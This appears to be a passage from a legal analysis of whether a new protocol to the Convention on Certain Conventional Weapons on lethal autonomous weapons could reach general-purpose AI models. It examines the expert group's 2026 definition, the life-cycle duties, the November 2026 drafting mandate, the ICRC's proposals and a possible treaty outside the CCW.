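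The preamble of the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines mentions the role of public conscience in the call for a total ban, but the duty to stop producing mines comes from the treaty's articles. Campaigners could use the Martens Clause in the same way to argue for a treaty on AI in war. Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker from Nigeria, makes a moral case of this kind without naming the clause. He wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to strictly regulate other autonomous weapons. He does not want to restrict AI as such, and hopes it will bring teaching to places with few teachers and speed up medicine.

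## Whether a new protocol on autonomous weapons could cover general-purpose models

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a treaty, which would most likely be a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's members agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an instrument. If existing humanitarian law does not cover the development of general-purpose models, the drafting talks are the nearest opportunity to extend it.

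### How the CCW works

The CCW's own articles mostly deal with matters such as scope and membership. The restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may choose which. A sixth protocol would therefore bind only the states that accepted it, even if every member had agreed to its text.

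The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The main reason to negotiate there is that the parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. But a protocol restricting American and Chinese AI companies would need both governments to agree.

Article 1 of the CCW originally limited the treaty to wars between states and occupations, the situations in common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions. A 2001 amendment added the internal conflicts in common Article 3. A protocol with this scope would have the same difficulty covering a peacetime training run as the Conventions do. The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), ties its definition of these weapons to "the scope of the application of the CCW", though that phrase is in square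 brackets.

States could give a new protocol a different scope, because the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war deals largely with clearing up after fighting ends, but it also encourages states to manufacture munitions in ways that leave fewer unexploded shells. A CCW protocol can therefore address peacetime manufacturing, though this measure is voluntary and applies only to munitions.

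### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition. It has four parts:

- There must be "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
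- The combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- It must be capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life.
- It must be able to do this without intervention by a human being operating the system.

A general-purpose model on its own fails at the first step because it is not combined with a weapon.

The word "capable" nevertheless makes the definition broad. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, the chair put on record that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. By contrast, the ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to blind. If an army builds a chatbot company's model into an autonomous weapon, it therefore doesn't matter that the company designed the model for office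 work.

The definition covers what an existing combination can do, and its parts have to be operating together. A general-purpose model is therefore not covered just because somebody could connect it to a gun, even though many such models could probably then help to find and attack a target. If a possible combination were enough, every laptop and hobby drone would already be part of an autonomous weapon.

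Sari identifies a more realistic way the definition could expand. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Sari doubts the chair's view that the new wording means the same. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. With such networks in mind, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) had objected to the phrase "integrated combination" because it could suggest that all the components must be in one physical unit.

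Suppose the defence ministry in the earlier example uses its adapted model to sort drone footage, and the results sometimes go to a battery that fires by itself. Sari warns that, on a literal reading of the text, equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare could count as a component merely because it may contribute to such an attack. The ministry might then have to review the model under Article 36. Even this reading, the broadest plausible one, applies only once the software is in a military network.

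### What the experts' text says about development

Most of the prohibitions in the December 2025 draft restate existing law. States may not use inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, direct any autonomous weapon at civilians, or use one if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The draft also provides for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Armies should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the operation.

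Another part covers the weapon's whole life cycle. States should:

- conduct legal reviews, and review any later change with a significant impact on how the weapon finds and attacks targets;
- test the weapon in realistic simulations;
- train the people who will use it;
- reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets;
- reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily.

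Three clauses in the December 2025 draft mention development or production more directly. One states that IHL "applies fully to the development and use" of autonomous weapons. The duty to review a new weapon during its development is enough to explain this wording, which otherwise seems to contradict the view that IHL leaves development to other treaties. A second clause requires states to take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing these weapons.

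The remaining clause would have gone further than existing IHL. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair removed the corresponding paragraph from the final draft on 3 September 2026. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The chair said the matter might return in future negotiations, but even the original clause covered only complete, unlawful weapons.

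The states had also adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that discussions and policy measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. This principle is not legally binding. It would be compatible with some light duties on AI companies, such as keeping records of their tests, but would plainly conflict with a limit on the capability of commercial models. Another principle calls for risk assessments during design, development and testing, but only for weapon systems.

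Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye went further and put on record that nothing in the text should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data. This is one government's reading, and Türkiye opposes a binding treaty altogether. But the forum works by consensus, so one government can block a clause to the contrary.

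### The mandate of November 2026

The expert group's report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

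Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the experts' report was a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference. That would be a large majority in a vote, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

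The parties reached the compromise early on 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States and others opposed. Campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator.

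The mandate to draft an instrument leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so the negotiations could produce a protocol, a political declaration or nothing. The mandate covers autonomous weapons, and a delegation that wanted to add general-purpose AI would first have to persuade all the others to widen it.

### The four stages under the experts' text

The September 2026 definition gives a surprising result when applied to the example:

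| Situation | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Which rules would apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a company trains a commercial model | No, there is no weapon | None of the new ones |
| Release: the public gets access | No, for the same reason | None of the new ones |
| Adaptation: the ministry prepares the model to rank targets for an officer | No, because an officer will decide on each attack | Existing law on weapons reviews |
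| Targeting: the officer chooses from the list | No, because the officer intervenes | Existing law on attacks |
| Variation: the ministry connects the model to armed drones that choose and strike targets themselves | Yes | The new rules as well as existing law |

A protocol based on this definition would cover less of the example than existing IHL does. It would leave out even the wartime use of the model, because an officer who approves suggestions without looking at the evidence still intervenes. The exception would be if Sari's broad reading counted the ranking software as part of a network with an autonomous weapon. Negotiators could address this by specifying how much attention an approval requires, which would probably save more civilians than trying to regulate the original training.

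In the drone variation, the system consists of the drones, their munitions and sensors, and the ministry's copy of the model. The copy that answers the public's questions does not operate together with any weapon. The boundary is harder to draw if the drones send their pictures to the company's servers and the model there picks the target. Those servers would then be running part of the weapon system while the drones are in the air, although the same model could also be answering the public's questions at the time.

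Hacking may be the hardest case, because one piece of software can both find the target and do the damage. If a military command gave an AI agent the tools to break into power stations and let it choose which ones to sabotage, the attack could kill people without any separate hardware. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this agent is an autonomous weapon. But the weapon would be the agent with its tools and orders, and the company that trained the underlying model would not have created a weapon by training it.

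### Could the duties pass back to the supplier?

A rule for weapon developers can affect the companies that supply them. The expert group's draft makes states responsible for its life-cycle measures, but a ministry using a general-purpose model could not carry them out without information from the company that developed it. The ministry would want to know how the company chose its training data so that it could reduce bias in data sets, and it would need to know when the company updates the model so that it could review significant changes. A manufacturer that put the model in its drones would demand similar information because its own customer would ask for it.

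A new protocol would probably reach general-purpose models through procurement. The programme for an event that the research institute SIPRI held during the March session (listed in UNODA, 2026) describes procurement as the phase when states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A contract can require the supplier to disclose test results and give warning of updates.

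The December 2025 draft would require states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations relating to autonomous weapons by persons under their jurisdiction. A government could use such a clause to justify legislation punishing a company that knowingly helps build an unlawful weapon. It would be hard to justify applying the clause to a company that sells a general model to thousands of businesses, one of which later turns out to make drones. If the model's weights are published, the developer and the weapon maker may have no relationship, so the weapon maker would have to do its own testing.

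The predictability requirement is probably the one that could influence frontier AI most. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the group's July draft required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If armies took the requirement seriously, they might have to keep today's general-purpose models out of autonomous weapons, because developers often cannot explain these models' outputs. Companies that wanted to supply models for these weapons would then have a reason to build ones they could explain, but other companies could carry on as before.

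### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC supports the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, but its August 2026 paper proposes two additions. Under the first, states would be forbidden "in all circumstances to develop and use" autonomous weapons that target people. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because the status of other objects can change before the strike. For example, a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

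The ICRC's longer position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It proposes limits on where, when and for how long all other autonomous weapons operate. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians, and a person would have to be able to intervene.

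The ban on developing anti-personnel systems is the most far-reaching of these rules because it would apply before any war. The ministry would break it as soon as it started adapting its model for drones that hunt people, even if the drones never flew. The company's earlier work would still be lawful because the company was not developing such a weapon.

The ICRC's definition also shows how little this debate has to do with frontier AI. It includes mines, because it does not require a weapon to use AI. The paper excludes decision-support systems, however advanced the models they use. A protocol based on this definition would therefore leave out most of what AI companies sell.

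The position paper also claims that existing IHL prohibits developing certain autonomous weapons, as well as using them. This is hard to reconcile with the general rules, though it makes sense as a consequence of weapons reviews. The ICRC's wish for an explicit ban suggests that the law is at least unclear on this point.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that lose patience with consensus can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. According to Le Poidevin's report for Reuters, In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons. Those countries could adopt the treaty by a vote, apply it in peace as well as war, ban development and production, and require members to enforce the ban against companies.

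Such a treaty would remove two of the obstacles in the CCW, the veto and the inherited scope, but it would not bind states that stayed out. Reuters (2026) names Russia and the United States among the opponents of new binding rules, and many of the leading AI developers are American. The states behind a breakaway treaty would also still be trying to ban weapons, and nothing in their campaign so far suggests that they want to stop companies from training general-purpose models.

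States could agree to cover general-purpose models in a new protocol on autonomous weapons, since they can put whatever they agree on into a treaty. Whether the result would be IHL depends on the clause. A duty to keep human control over attacks would be IHL, while a ban on developing anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be arms control, even in the same treaty. A rule requiring a licence to train a model above a certain capability would be even further from IHL, because it would not regulate fighting and would apply to a product that is not a weapon and that most customers want for peaceful purposes.

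The branch of law a rule belongs to affects what the negotiators have to design, even if it makes no difference to the people the rule protects. A commander's use of a weapon leaves evidence on the battlefield, and states can punish violations afterwards. A limit on training would be of little use unless inspectors could check it while the chips were running, which would require access to commercial data centres and agreement on what to measure. The CCW has no inspectors, and the need for verification was already an objection to a production ban on blinding lasers.
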